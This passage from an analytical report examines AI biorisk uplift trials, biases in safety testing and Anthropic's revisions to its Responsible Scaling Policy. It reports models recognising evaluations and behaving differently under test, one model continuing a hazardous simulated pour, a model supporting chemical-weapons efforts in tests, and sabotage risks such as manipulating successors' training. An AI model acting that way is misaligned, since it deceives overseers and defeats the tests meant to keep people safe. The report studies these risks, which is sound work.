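The alternative to a quiz is an uplift trial. Anthropic ran a small one in a laboratory in 2024, with eight participants and basic protocols. It reports in *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) that it saw no benefit from Claude, but that everyone did surprisingly well, including those who had only the internet. This hinted that tacit knowledge might be less of an obstacle than many people had supposed, but a trial with eight participants is too small to establish that.

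Anthropic also ran larger written trials. Participants had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon, and biodefense experts graded the plans. People with only the internet scored 25 percent. Those who also had Claude Opus 4, with its safeguards removed, scored 63 percent, or 2.53 times as much. The ratio for the weaker Claude Sonnet 4 was 1.70, and Anthropic's trigger was 2.8. Every plan written with Opus 4 still contained critical failures.

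Anthropic then helped to pay for a much larger laboratory trial through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They came to a laboratory in Massachusetts for up to 39 four-hour sessions between June and August 2025. Half, chosen at random, could use the internet. The other half could also use the leading models of the time from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers. These were mostly models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3, because GPT-5 came out only in the last few weeks of the trial.

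All participants worked on five tasks: measuring small volumes of liquid, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a harmless virus and measuring RNA. Together these tasks resemble much of the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Staff gave them goals but no protocols, and they had to choose the materials they needed from a list that included irrelevant ones. The main measure of success was completing the three middle tasks.

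Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2 percent), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. A larger share of the AI group succeeded at growing cells (68.8 percent, compared with 55.3 percent), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. An analysis they devised afterward pooled the tasks and estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success on a typical task by 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. It gave an 86 percent probability that AI helped at all.

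*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), from the same month, found a much larger effect, but it tested novices on computers rather than in a laboratory. It gave 57 novices biology questions and programming tasks. Those with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87. The low end of that interval is slightly above the high end of the estimate for a typical laboratory task. The difference suggests that the models could supply a lot of correct information that novices could not turn into working experiments.

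Later work complicates this explanation by suggesting that fewer participants failed at the bench than first appeared. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, re-examined the chat transcripts and laboratory notebooks from the 2025 trial. For the DNA task, participants had to choose the right fragments from a set of 17 before assembling them. Hong and colleagues had counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, of whom only 12 produced the correct DNA. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used a combination and a method that could have worked, so the success rate for the hands-on part may have been as high as 41 percent instead of 21 percent.

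The models had often given the participants wrong advice, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. The newer models also handle badly written questions much better. A new trial might therefore find a larger benefit, but this is uncertain because the people who chose the wrong fragments might have failed later for some other reason.

### What an inconclusive result implies

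Someone who wants proof of danger before requiring a safeguard can point out that the interval includes 1, the value for no effect, so by that standard the trial gives no reason to require anything. Someone who wants proof of safety would keep the safeguard, because at the interval's upper end AI makes success 2.62 times as likely. Both are using the same data, so the choice of default decides whether the safeguard is required.

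The precautionary default does not specify, however, how much help would be too much. A developer must decide this before concluding that a model is safe enough, and Hong and colleagues say there is no consensus on it. The trial would not rule out a doubling of a novice's chance of success at a typical task, but it would roughly rule out a tripling. Anthropic's figure of 2.8 would have fallen just above the top of the interval, though it was for written plans and may not suit laboratory work. A developer that insisted on proof of safety could therefore still have learned something from the trial if it had chosen a limit beforehand, whereas choosing the limit afterward would have let it justify either decision.

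Ratios can also mislead when success is rare. If 6.6 percent of novices succeed without AI, about 17 percent would succeed with it at the high end of the interval, or an extra 11 people in every hundred. METR's post, a personal account by a researcher who helped run the trial, gives 15 percentage points as an example of a future result that would clarify what AI means for biosecurity policy.

A larger trial would narrow the interval. Hong and colleagues chose the number of participants expecting 19 percent of the internet group and 40 percent of the AI group to finish. Because so few finished, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By the standard formula, a trial with a 90 percent chance of detecting a rise from 6.6 to 13.2 percent would need roughly 350 people in each group, more than four times as many as this one had.

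Time is probably a bigger obstacle than money. The trial cost $1.9 million, less than the estimated $2.9 million for a leading biology benchmark. But preparing and running it took four people more than a year, and developers released four new leading models while it was under way. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, Anthropic's original policy would have required a complete new round of tests within the eight months between the first session and publication.

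The METR post therefore proposes running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. If a trial reveals a danger, the developer can tighten the safeguards on a model it has already released. The post accepts that this works only if the release is reversible and the risk in the meantime is tolerable. If a model's weights will be published, the developer has to run the slower trial before release.

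Even an inconclusive trial can reduce uncertainty. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasters' estimates of biological risk moved noticeably closer together after they saw the result of such a trial and each other's forecasts. The result surprised most of the experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. These shifts could help justify a higher trigger, but only for models that were already out of date.

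The trial also addressed only one danger, a novice learning laboratory skills. Trials with experts designing new weapons will be harder, because experts are harder to recruit and success is harder to define. Quizzes also leave open how much a model would help such experts. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risks, obtained record scores from an unreleased model in August 2026 but remained uncertain how much the model would help in practice. It called the model's potential to assist experts with sophisticated planning a critical concern.

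### Errors that make a model look safer

The precautionary reply is stronger if tests tend to err in one direction. Under-elicitation, in which testers or trial participants fail to get a model to show everything it can do, makes tests understate the model's abilities. In the 2025 laboratory trial, 40 percent of the people with AI never uploaded a photograph of their work, although the models could interpret images. An attacker with months to prepare might learn to use a model better than students did after a four-hour course, and might have tools that others had built around the model since its release. But participants who used the models more heavily were no better at growing cells, so practice alone may not make much difference.

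*LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026) caught a case of under-elicitation by giving AI agents hints. It took 20 decisions from the records of real laboratories and asked the agents what experiment to run next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, met about 41 percent of the grading criteria, but a one-sentence hint was often enough to show that an agent had the knowledge it needed. A tester who recorded only the score without hints would have underestimated what the agent could do for a user who knew what to ask.

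Models can also often tell a test from real use. If they behave better in tests, their scores will make them look safer than they are. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that measures how reliably models recognize tests and how easy each test is to recognize. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.7 voiced suspicion that it was being tested in about 9 percent of transcripts from one alignment evaluation. It also describes how OpenAI and the safety lab Apollo Research trained models not to scheme and saw less covert behavior but more awareness of being tested, so some of the improvement may have come from that awareness.

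The evidence that models behave differently when they recognize a test is mixed. *SayDo* (2026) tested models on hazardous tasks, some of which involved controlling a simulated robot. Where the models' reasoning was visible, it suggested that they suspected a test in 19 percent of single-exchange episodes and 6 percent of those where they controlled the robot step by step. Most of these cases came from one model, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. It acted unsafely in 24 percent of the episodes in which it suspected a test and 39 percent of the others, a pattern that would make tests too reassuring. But overall, suspecting a test had no systematic effect on the models' behavior. In one episode, the model reasoned that the task was a simulated test in which refusing might be the correct response, and it went ahead with a hazardous pour anyway.

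*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews other experiments with conflicting results on whether reasoning about tests changes a model's behavior. In one, adding or removing such reasoning changed how often models acted covertly. In another, it had at most a small effect on open-weight models' answers. Researchers have also found that the direction of the effect varies between models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), based on experiments with 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless testers specify which kind of awareness they measured.

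Most of this evidence concerns how models behave, whereas a biology test measures what they can do. Recognizing a biology test lowers a model's score only if the model then deliberately underperforms. Under-elicitation is therefore a better reason than test recognition for a wide buffer on a biological threshold, while test recognition matters more for judging whether a model is trustworthy. Mowshowitz thinks recognition could undermine alignment tests quite a bit, and much more if the model is dangerously misaligned. If so, those tests are least reliable when a developer most needs them, and running more of them would not help much.

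### Errors that make a model look more dangerous

Knowledge quizzes can err in the opposite direction, by overstating how much a model would help a novice. Experts write the questions in technical language, so a model's score measures how it responds to well-posed questions. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice a wrong answer. In the 2025 trial, people in both groups said YouTube had helped them more than any single AI model had, perhaps because watching someone handle cells teaches more than reading about it. The low scores on *LabBench* also suggest that quizzes overstate practical ability, since similar models outperform experts on quizzes but usually cannot pick the experiment that a real laboratory ran next.

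Not everyone accepts that quizzes exaggerate the danger. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that developers have taken false comfort from the idea that tacit knowledge is a barrier. They discuss a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb. His success shows that one determined person can master difficult practical work, although making an explosive is different from growing a virus. The reanalysis of the 2025 trial partly supports them, because it found that bad advice explained some of what had looked like a lack of skill.

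So errors in biology tests can make models look either safer or more dangerous than they are. If a developer's trigger is a quiz score, under-elicitation makes the trigger too late, and the difference between quizzes and laboratory work makes it too early. Nobody knows which error is larger. The unequal harms of the two mistakes can still justify a wide buffer, but people who make the precautionary reply can't assume that correcting the test will always reveal more danger, because the laboratory trial was a sharper test than the quizzes and it lowered people's estimates of the danger.

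Whether an additional test helps depends on whether it shares the faults of the existing ones. Suppose a developer averages the results of four quizzes, each with an error whose standard deviation is 17.3, the figure in the earlier illustration. If the errors are independent, the standard deviation for the average is 8.7. But suppose part of the error, with a standard deviation of 15, is common to all four quizzes because they measure answering questions rather than doing the work. The figure for the average is then 15.6, and more quizzes of the same kind cannot bring it below 15, though a different kind of test could.

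Agents can take some of the newer tests as soon as a new model is ready. For example, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a set of 100 routine tasks in November 2026, in which agents interpret raw experimental data. OpenAI built it because tests based on charts and images from scientific papers may miss the ambiguity of ordinary laboratory work. The test still doesn't include novices, so somebody will have to check from time to time whether its scores predict what people achieve in the lab.

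### Applying a threshold and revising it

Developers can act before tests settle the question, as two did in 2025. In May, Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards for Claude Opus 4. In the written planning trial, the model's result of 2.53 was below the trigger of 2.8. But the score of 63 percent had a margin of 13 points, and a score of 70 percent would have reached the trigger, so the trial could not rule out that the model had reached it. Anthropic called the decision precautionary. In July, OpenAI treated ChatGPT Agent, a system that browses the web and carries out tasks on a computer, as having High capability in biology and chemistry. It switched on the corresponding safeguards, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm.

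Both companies did what the precautionary reply recommends, which was relatively easy because both had a safeguard that let them release the product. The laboratory trial later suggested that models of that generation gave novices only modest help, but this does not make either decision a mistake, since neither company had the result at the time.

Once a developer switches on a safeguard, it can also test whether the safeguard is working. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic's classifiers did not cover its contractors' conversations from May 2025 until April 2026. A routine check that the classifiers were running everywhere could have found this gap within days, without any advances in evaluation science. A better measure of the model's knowledge of biology would not have found it. Developers who add tests would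 benefit from including checks like this.

In all of this, the developer leaves the threshold where it is and applies it cautiously, acting as if the model has reached it when the evidence is unclear. Revising a threshold is a different decision because it changes what the developer must do about every later model. Uncertainty about whether Claude Opus 4 had crossed the threshold was not evidence that the threshold was in the wrong place. Yet Anthropic treated the zone of ambiguity as a reason both to apply the safeguards in 2025 and to restructure the policy in February 2026. Proponents of the precautionary reply support applying the safeguards for that reason but object to restructuring the policy for it.

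A better test can justify a revision, but often a smaller one than changing the threshold. Suppose further trials showed that models with excellent quiz scores gave novices no useful help in the laboratory. The developer would have good reason to use laboratory results as its trigger instead of quiz scores. This would loosen the commitment, because some models would no longer need the safeguards that the old trigger required, but the threshold itself would still be significant help to a novice.

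Caution in applying a threshold can also give developers less reason to find out whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic did not repeat the planning trial for Claude Opus 4.6 because the model was going to have the ASL-3 safeguards anyway. That saved money, but if the safeguards are unnecessary, biologists will keep getting refusals and nobody will learn that the refusals could stop. A rule against loosening would make this worse, because a developer has little reason to spend $1.9 million on evidence that a model is harmless if it isn't allowed to act on that evidence.

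Mowshowitz shares Karnofsky's worry that a ban on loosening rules would keep them weak, and he would let developers relax a rule when they have good evidence. But he wants a much higher standard of evidence than developers now apply, especially when a model is waiting for release. He also wants developers to accept some real disadvantages by keeping to a rule even after they have come to think it is wrong. He currently expects that if a model crossed a threshold in a way that seemed harmless, its developer would change the threshold or find some other way to ignore the result.

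## How strict commitments affect judgment inside a company

Mowshowitz's prediction that a developer would find some way around an inconvenient threshold is a guess about behavior inside a company, which outsiders can rarely check. The fullest inside account comes from Karnofsky, who began advising Anthropic on its Responsible Scaling Policy in about late 2024 and joined full-time in January 2025 with the policy as his main job. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he argues that the strict version of the policy did some good but made the company's judgment worse.

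His testimony is good evidence that at least one senior person felt the pressures he describes, but weaker evidence that those pressures affected any decision. He doesn't name a decision they changed, and he says he doesn't think Anthropic made any unreasonable calls. He also began pushing for the rewrite in February 2025, three months before Anthropic switched on its ASL-3 safeguards, so he may have interpreted later events in light of a view he already held. The critics' evidence is also limited, because it consists mostly of remembered conversations and inferences from what Anthropic has published.

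### Goals within reach and goals out of reach

Karnofsky credits the strict policy with one partial success. He believes Anthropic's models resist jailbreaks on certain dangerous topics much better than they would have without something like the RSP. Researchers prioritized the classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to make the models withstand jailbreaks.

Inventing the classifiers was only part of the work. Engineers had to fit them into the systems that serve Claude and keep them cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the classifiers had blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and get the companies that host Claude to follow the same rules. These people had different managers and other priorities, but according to Karnofsky, they cooperated because everyone knew the company had publicly declared the goal and its leaders supported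 it. Anthropic also published a report explaining why it believed the safeguards met its standard. When someone later proposed changing a classifier, colleagues often pointed out that they would have to explain the change in the report's next update.

Karnofsky is unsure whether all this was worth the effort. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, doubts it was much of a success, because he thinks the classifiers would barely slow a serious attacker. He said he had spent only about five hours thinking about it. Another commenter replied that an attacker who has to send many queries to find a jailbreak is easier to catch.

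Karnofsky thinks the policy had mixed effects on Anthropic's security. It led the company to expand its security work faster and to concentrate on protecting model weights, especially by limiting how quickly data can leave its systems. He thinks these limits were a reasonable bet but worries that they took effort away from many small, dull improvements that would have helped against more kinds of attack.

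Staff also disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. Some thought it required protection against skilled employees with authorized access to the weights, a goal Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others thought it did not, and he believes Anthropic probably met that lower standard even without the new limits. He worries more generally that when people find a requirement unreasonable, they work hard to satisfy its wording and lose sight of its purpose.

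The requirements above ASL-3 were harder to meet, and work on them lacked the urgency that had driven the work on ASL-3. Staff generally understood ASL-4 and ASL-5 to require protecting the weights from state-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance that models would cross the relevant thresholds within two years. Karnofsky thought the company could be ready by then only by pausing development, possibly for years, or by restricting the use of models so severely that it would have much the same effect. Staff could try approaches that were unlikely to work, or they could make gradual improvements and hope that the requirement would not apply soon.

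He concludes that a commitment motivates people best when it is ambitious but achievable. He says a runner will finish a five-kilometer race faster by trying for a personal record than for a world record.

But the threat of having to stop may also have motivated the work on jailbreaks. If the safeguards had not been ready in May 2025, Anthropic would have had to break its policy to release Claude Opus 4. Karnofsky thinks the threat mattered less than the publicly declared goal, and that embarrassment and bad performance reviews are still strong incentives. Anthropic completed a roadmap goal early in October 2026 without such a threat, which somewhat supports his view, though the company had chosen its goals partly because they were achievable. Mowshowitz fears that Anthropic will invest too little in precautions if it no longer faces the prospect of having to stop. One successful project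 under each policy is too little evidence to show who is right.

The original safeguards were supposed to be strong enough to keep the risk low. If a company instead sets its goals by what its staff can achieve, they may work hard and meet those goals while the risk remains high. Karnofsky's solution was to move the demanding standard into Anthropic's recommendations for the industry, where it remains in writing but nobody is obliged to meet it.

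### Pressure to find that a model is safe

Karnofsky's most serious criticism of the strict policy concerns risk assessment. His argument runs as follows.

1. If a model reached one of the higher thresholds, the old policy would have required Anthropic to pause or slow down drastically, because it could not build the safeguards in time.
2. Declaring that a model had reached such a threshold could therefore have done the company great damage. It would have had little public benefit, because the evidence would have been too ambiguous to persuade anyone else to slow down.
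3. The people who had to make that judgment worked for the company.
4. They were under enormous pressure to find that the model lacked the ability, or that the safeguards would be strong enough.

Conclusion: people assess risk more honestly when a finding of danger does not automatically trigger a pause.

Williams and Freund accept that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that thresholds had been reached, and that this could have created a misleading picture of the risk.

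Such pressure can affect even honest people. Suppose, with invented numbers, that clearing a dangerous model would do 100 units of harm, an unnecessary pause 50, and an unnecessary classifier 5. If declaring the threshold reached means running a classifier, the company should declare it once the probability of danger exceeds 5/(5 + 100), or about 5 percent. If declaring it means a pause, the company should wait until the probability exceeds 50/(50 + 100), or about 33 percent. An assessor who keeps these harms in mind will want the danger to be about seven times as probable before reporting it when the consequence is a pause, even though the test results are the same.

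This is consistent with Anthropic's caution over Claude Opus 4, when caution meant applying safeguards the company had nearly finished. Karnofsky felt the strongest pressure over thresholds whose safeguards did not exist.

A company could reduce the distortion by having its evaluators report only how probable the danger is and letting other people decide how to respond. Karnofsky's remedy was to remove the automatic pause. Under the 2026 policy, a Risk Report describes how high the risk is and does not have to show that Anthropic has met a fixed standard.

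Anthropic published its first Risk Report with the new policy, so the report is an early test of this remedy. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* found that the section on automated AI research did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about use of the model, and METR thought the survey's size, wording and framing made it poor evidence about the overall risk. Anthropic may still have been candid, but removing the pause was evidently not enough to make the assessment rigorous, and the company still had commercial reasons to prefer a reassuring conclusion.

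### The same pressure on the rule itself

If the prospect of a pause can bias someone's judgment of a model, it can also bias their judgment of the rule that requires the pause. Karnofsky was working for Anthropic, which stood to lose a great deal by keeping its commitments, when he concluded that they were unreasonable. His conclusion may still be right. But the strong claim, that revisions should only ever tighten a framework, depends on distrust of developers, and his testimony supports that distrust. His testimony is more persuasive than a critic's would be because he thinks well of his colleagues and still says that they worked under this pressure.

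Outsiders can find it hard to tell whether such pressure affected a revision. Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. According to Karnofsky, staff had disagreed about what the standard meant. Anthropic may have been clarifying an ambiguous rule, or it may have chosen the easier reading because the deadline had arrived, and outsiders would have seen the same revision either way.

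Even so, Karnofsky's testimony is a poor argument for a flat ban on loosening. A developer that cannot raise its threshold can still decide that its model has not reached it. The ban would shift the pressure from the wording of the rule to the interpretation of tests. Outsiders are less likely to notice its effects there, because very few people can check whether evaluators read an ambiguous result too generously, whereas anyone can compare two versions of a policy. In the earlier numerical illustration, the ban did better than free revision only when the developer's bias was large, and only if the developer still tightened honestly. If bias also affects the tests, the ban loses some of that advantage and still prevents justified corrections.

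A better response to the distrust is to leave the judgment to people whose employer would not lose from a pause. Karnofsky supports outside review but was reluctant to require it soon. A reviewer with access to secret information would have great credibility, and Anthropic would have little recourse against an unreasonable review because it would be hard to argue in public about details it could not reveal. Independent reviewers are also hard to find, because many Anthropic employees have friends in AI safety organizations and may become major donors to them. Karnofsky thinks government agencies are unlikely to want to comment publicly on one company's practices.

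Despite these difficulties, Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators by November 2026, according to Amodei. These are outsiders with access similar to an employee's. If outsiders can judge how dangerous a model is, they can also judge whether the evidence supports a higher threshold. A company could then still correct its rules without being the only judge of whether a correction was justified.

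### Critics who also thought the old policy unworkable

Habryka agrees with Karnofsky that Anthropic could not have met its future security commitments. He says he told Anthropic employees this for years and predicted that the company would change the ASL-4 security thresholds before it had to meet them. Employees told him to defer to the company's security experts. Habryka has no stake in defending the company, so his agreement makes Karnofsky's claim more credible. He adds that if Anthropic was this overconfident about computer security, where experts have decades of experience, it may be even more overconfident about whether its models are trustworthy.

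Habryka and Karnofsky disagree about what Anthropic owes people after making the commitments. Several employees had assured Habryka that the RSP bound the company in advance. One of them, Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger, had insisted in a public exchange with him that the text made the conditions for a pause very clear. In the comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Hubinger replied that he had only been describing what the policy contained and had not meant that Anthropic would never change it. He added that the case for such policies had always depended on their becoming regulation, which he now thought extremely unlikely.

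Habryka answered with the analogy of a LessWrong user who worries about privacy. The staff tell him that the site's policy clearly promises never to share his private messages. A week later, they use a clause in the policy to amend it, then share the messages. The user would feel deceived even though the clause had always been there.

He also says that people relied on the commitments when making their own plans. Some told him that America had to build powerful AI before China. When he objected that China would steal the weights, they answered that Anthropic had promised to prevent that. He thinks some of them would have chosen a different strategy if they had known the promise was unrealistic. Another commenter had discussed high-security AI many times with funders and policy groups about a year earlier and had never heard anyone mention Anthropic's policy, so it is hard to say how many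 people it misled.

Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic was right to announce the change openly instead of quietly breaking its commitments later, and that almost nobody wants the company to pause senselessly just because it once promised to. But he thinks it should still lose trust over the change. He believes earlier versions of the policy did a lot of good because Anthropic treated breaking them as a serious matter.

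Both men therefore want loosening to damage a company's reputation, even when the company has good reasons for it, but neither wants to ban it. Such a penalty would discourage casual revisions while still letting a company abandon a commitment that had become harmful. It would work least well when the stakes are high, because a developer that stands to gain billions from a release can tolerate a good deal of embarrassment. Karnofsky thinks the penalty is already too severe. He accepts that revising a policy should involve some friction, though somewhat less than he faced over the February rewrite, and wants people to judge each change on its merits.

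Williams and Freund first reacted negatively to the rewrite, mainly because Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause. They still think a real pause would have been a credible signal of danger and might have led others to act. They don't think a Risk Report that called the risk unacceptable but defended a release anyway would have the same effect.

They became more favorable after comparing Anthropic's three options. It could keep the commitment and pause, which it said would leave it unable to do safety research. It could keep the commitment and rely on the escape clause, but then it would have an incentive to argue that its contribution to the risk was small even when it was not. They preferred the third option, which was to drop the commitment, explain why, and offer something in return. They valued the new Risk Reports, particularly because these also cover models that only Anthropic's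 staff use. They also welcomed a promise to make a significant effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguard if the cost was similar.

Their change of mind carries some weight because they are outside the company and began as critics. But they changed their minds partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to keep the commitment, so losing it worried them less than it worried others. Someone who had expected Anthropic to pause would see a larger loss. The incentive they found in the escape clause also remains, since Anthropic may still defend a release partly by comparing its models with its rivals'. They also fear that other companies will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing anything comparable.

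### Restraint that no rule required

If Karnofsky is right, Anthropic should hold back when it sees good reason to, even without a rule. In October 2026, Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI published nine complaints about the company, including that its new policy had abandoned the commitment to slow down or stop. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* that Amodei defended the revision as necessary for flexibility. Constantin (2026) reports in *I take responsibility* that Amodei also listed nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic.

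Anthropic put very strict biological safeguards on Claude. Amodei said that biologists joke about them and that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. The company's policy required these safeguards both before and after it was rewritten. Karnofsky credits the strict version of the policy with making them as good as they are, so they are better evidence for binding commitments than for flexible ones.

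Another decision supports Amodei more directly. Anthropic had its Mythos models in February 2026 but did not release them generally until June, once it had stronger safeguards against cyberattacks. Until then, only a small group of partners working on cyber defense could use them. Amodei said the delay probably used up a significant part of Anthropic's lead of several months. No version of the RSP had a threshold for cyberattacks, so Anthropic held back over a danger its strict rules had never covered.

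Mowshowitz accepts that the decisions on Amodei's list were expensive, but he suspects that other considerations forced Anthropic to make several of them, sometimes in ways the public could not see. Amodei acknowledged that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision.

These decisions did not satisfy many of the company's critics. Shortly before its shares began trading in November, a coalition organized by the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The organizers cited the February decision to drop the unilateral commitments to pause, according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO*. They also accused Anthropic of warning about self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so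 they probably had different reasons for signing. The statement shows that many people had lost confidence in Anthropic, but it is weak evidence about whether the flexible policy made the company less careful.

On November 30, Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new advanced models and delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that the company wanted time to better protect the model's weights and improve its alignment, and that it might extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January. Amodei said no security incident had prompted the decision. Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and was moving more than 100 others, including several senior leaders.

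Amodei also promised that Anthropic would wait 14 days after training each model that advances the frontier before using it for research on improving later models. He wants the law to require every company to wait longer, perhaps 60 to 90 days.

People who favor flexible policies can reasonably take the November delay as evidence that a company may stop for safety when no rule requires it and before anything has gone wrong with the model. The delay also counts somewhat against Karnofsky's fear that a company that paused alone would look deluded and help its rivals. Anthropic's shares rose about 7 percent. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) reports that within hours OpenAI said it had taken a similar step with its own next flagship model. But a six-week delay is much milder than the indefinite pause that worried Karnofsky, and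 by November the leaders of several AI companies were already calling for a slower pace.

How much we can learn about Anthropic from the delay depends on how far it set the company back. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" when American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If the lead is three months, six weeks is half of it. The delay sets Anthropic back less if its nearest rival is also waiting, and the rise in the share price suggests that investors did not expect it to hurt the business much.

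Some invented numbers show why the cost of a delay matters. Suppose an observer thinks it equally likely that Anthropic would make large sacrifices for safety or only small ones. If the first kind of company would announce a six-week delay 80 percent of the time and the second kind 40 percent, the announcement raises the probability of the first kind from 50 to 67 percent. If the first kind would stop for a year 40 percent of the time and the second only 2 percent, a year-long stop would raise that probability from 50 to 95 percent. In April 2026, Mowshowitz promised to admit publicly that he had misjudged Anthropic if it ever paused for an extended period at an important cost, and a six-week delay is at best a borderline case of such a pause.

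A critic can also accept that the delay was costly and still see it as part of a race. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), posted under a pseudonym the day before Amodei's essay, argues that Anthropic plans to race to the most capable AI it can control, then pause and spend its lead on alignment research before going further. On that reading, a company that had decided not to slow down earlier would be expected to pause late in the race. CA23 also expects the lead to be less than a month by then, which would leave little time for the research. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) repeated that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a cost and sometimes doesn't.

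Examples of voluntary restraint are also a biased sample. Companies announce the pauses they choose to make, but outsiders seldom hear about those they considered and rejected. A commitment matters most in those rejected cases, when the company would prefer to continue. Neither the Mythos delay nor the November one shows what Anthropic would do in such a case. Karnofsky did not expect a policy like the RSP to make any leading developer slow down significantly on its own. The November delay does not contradict him, because the policy did not require it. If OpenAI resumed training in January while Anthropic still thought its own safeguards inadequate, Anthropic's response would be more informative.

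## The automated AI research threshold, 2024 to 2026

Anthropic introduced a threshold for automated AI research in October 2024 and has rewritten it four times since. The threshold addresses the fear that AI systems will take over the work of improving AI, and that progress will then be too fast for people to test and control the results. Nobody had seen this happen, so the drafters had little idea where the danger began or how to measure it. They also foresaw no safeguard comparable to the classifiers they were building for biological weapons, so caution could mean giving up a great deal.

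### Two levels and a rule for doubt

Under the October 2024 policy, a model would reach the threshold if it could either do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher or dramatically speed up "effective scaling", the combined growth in computing power and efficiency. Anthropic would then need at least ASL-3 security, and it expected to need more, especially if progress sped up dramatically. It also expected to need a strong argument about the risk that the model was pursuing goals its developers had not intended. It promised to set exact requirements once models could do the two-to-eight-hour software tasks that served as its checkpoint.

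In March 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* split the two abilities into separate thresholds. Replacing an entry-level researcher became AI R&D-4, which required ASL-3 security and an "affirmative case" explaining how the company had reduced the risks from misaligned models to an acceptable level. Dramatic acceleration became AI R&D-5, which required at least ASL-4 security, a level that would protect a model's weights from state-backed attackers.

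This revision mainly corrected a definition, since the two abilities might arrive years apart and do not pose the same danger. It also loosened one duty for the lower level and tightened another. Anthropic no longer expected to need more than ASL-3 security at that level, but it now required an affirmative case, which it had previously only expected to need.

Both versions also required Anthropic to treat a model as over a threshold unless it could show that this was unlikely. Anthropic later applied this rule to Claude Opus 4.

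### The judgment on Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic began practicing for the lower level before any model reached it. Its *Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Anthropic, 2025) assessed the risk that Claude Opus 4 would deliberately cause harm, and METR reviewed the assessment. A model working inside an AI company might, for example, manipulate the training of its successors or the evidence about their safety. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5, it promised a similar report for every later frontier model that was clearly more capable.

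On February 10, 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the AI R&D-4 threshold. It admitted that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective assessments than it would like, so it published a sabotage risk report as an added precaution. According to SOFX's *Anthropic Safety Report Finds AI Model Assisted Chemical Weapon Development in Testing* (2026), Anthropic rated the overall risk of catastrophe as very low in the 53-page report, even though the model had knowingly supported efforts toward chemical weapons in some tests. METR (2026) read an unredacted version and thought Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly.

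Anthropic's doubts did not clearly trigger its rule for uncertain cases, because a company can think something unlikely without being able to rule it out confidently. But treating Opus 4.6 as over the threshold would have required little more of Anthropic. ASL-3 security had been in place since May 2025, and the sabotage report covered much of what an affirmative case would. Anthropic voluntarily did most of what the precautionary reply recommends.

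If Opus 4.6 had formally crossed the threshold, the policy would have required a follow-up assessment to confirm that it did not also need the next standard. For AI research, that meant ruling out dramatic acceleration, and Anthropic could not have supplied the security it had promised at that level. The pressure on assessors that Karnofsky describes would have been strongest in this follow-up assessment.

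### One threshold in place of two

Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the lower level. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a single threshold, for AI that can fully automate or dramatically accelerate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development, energy and AI itself. For now, Anthropic would test models against this threshold only in AI research, where its working definition was a model that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year".

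| | Entry-level researcher (2025) | Dramatic acceleration (2025) | Single threshold (since February 2026) |
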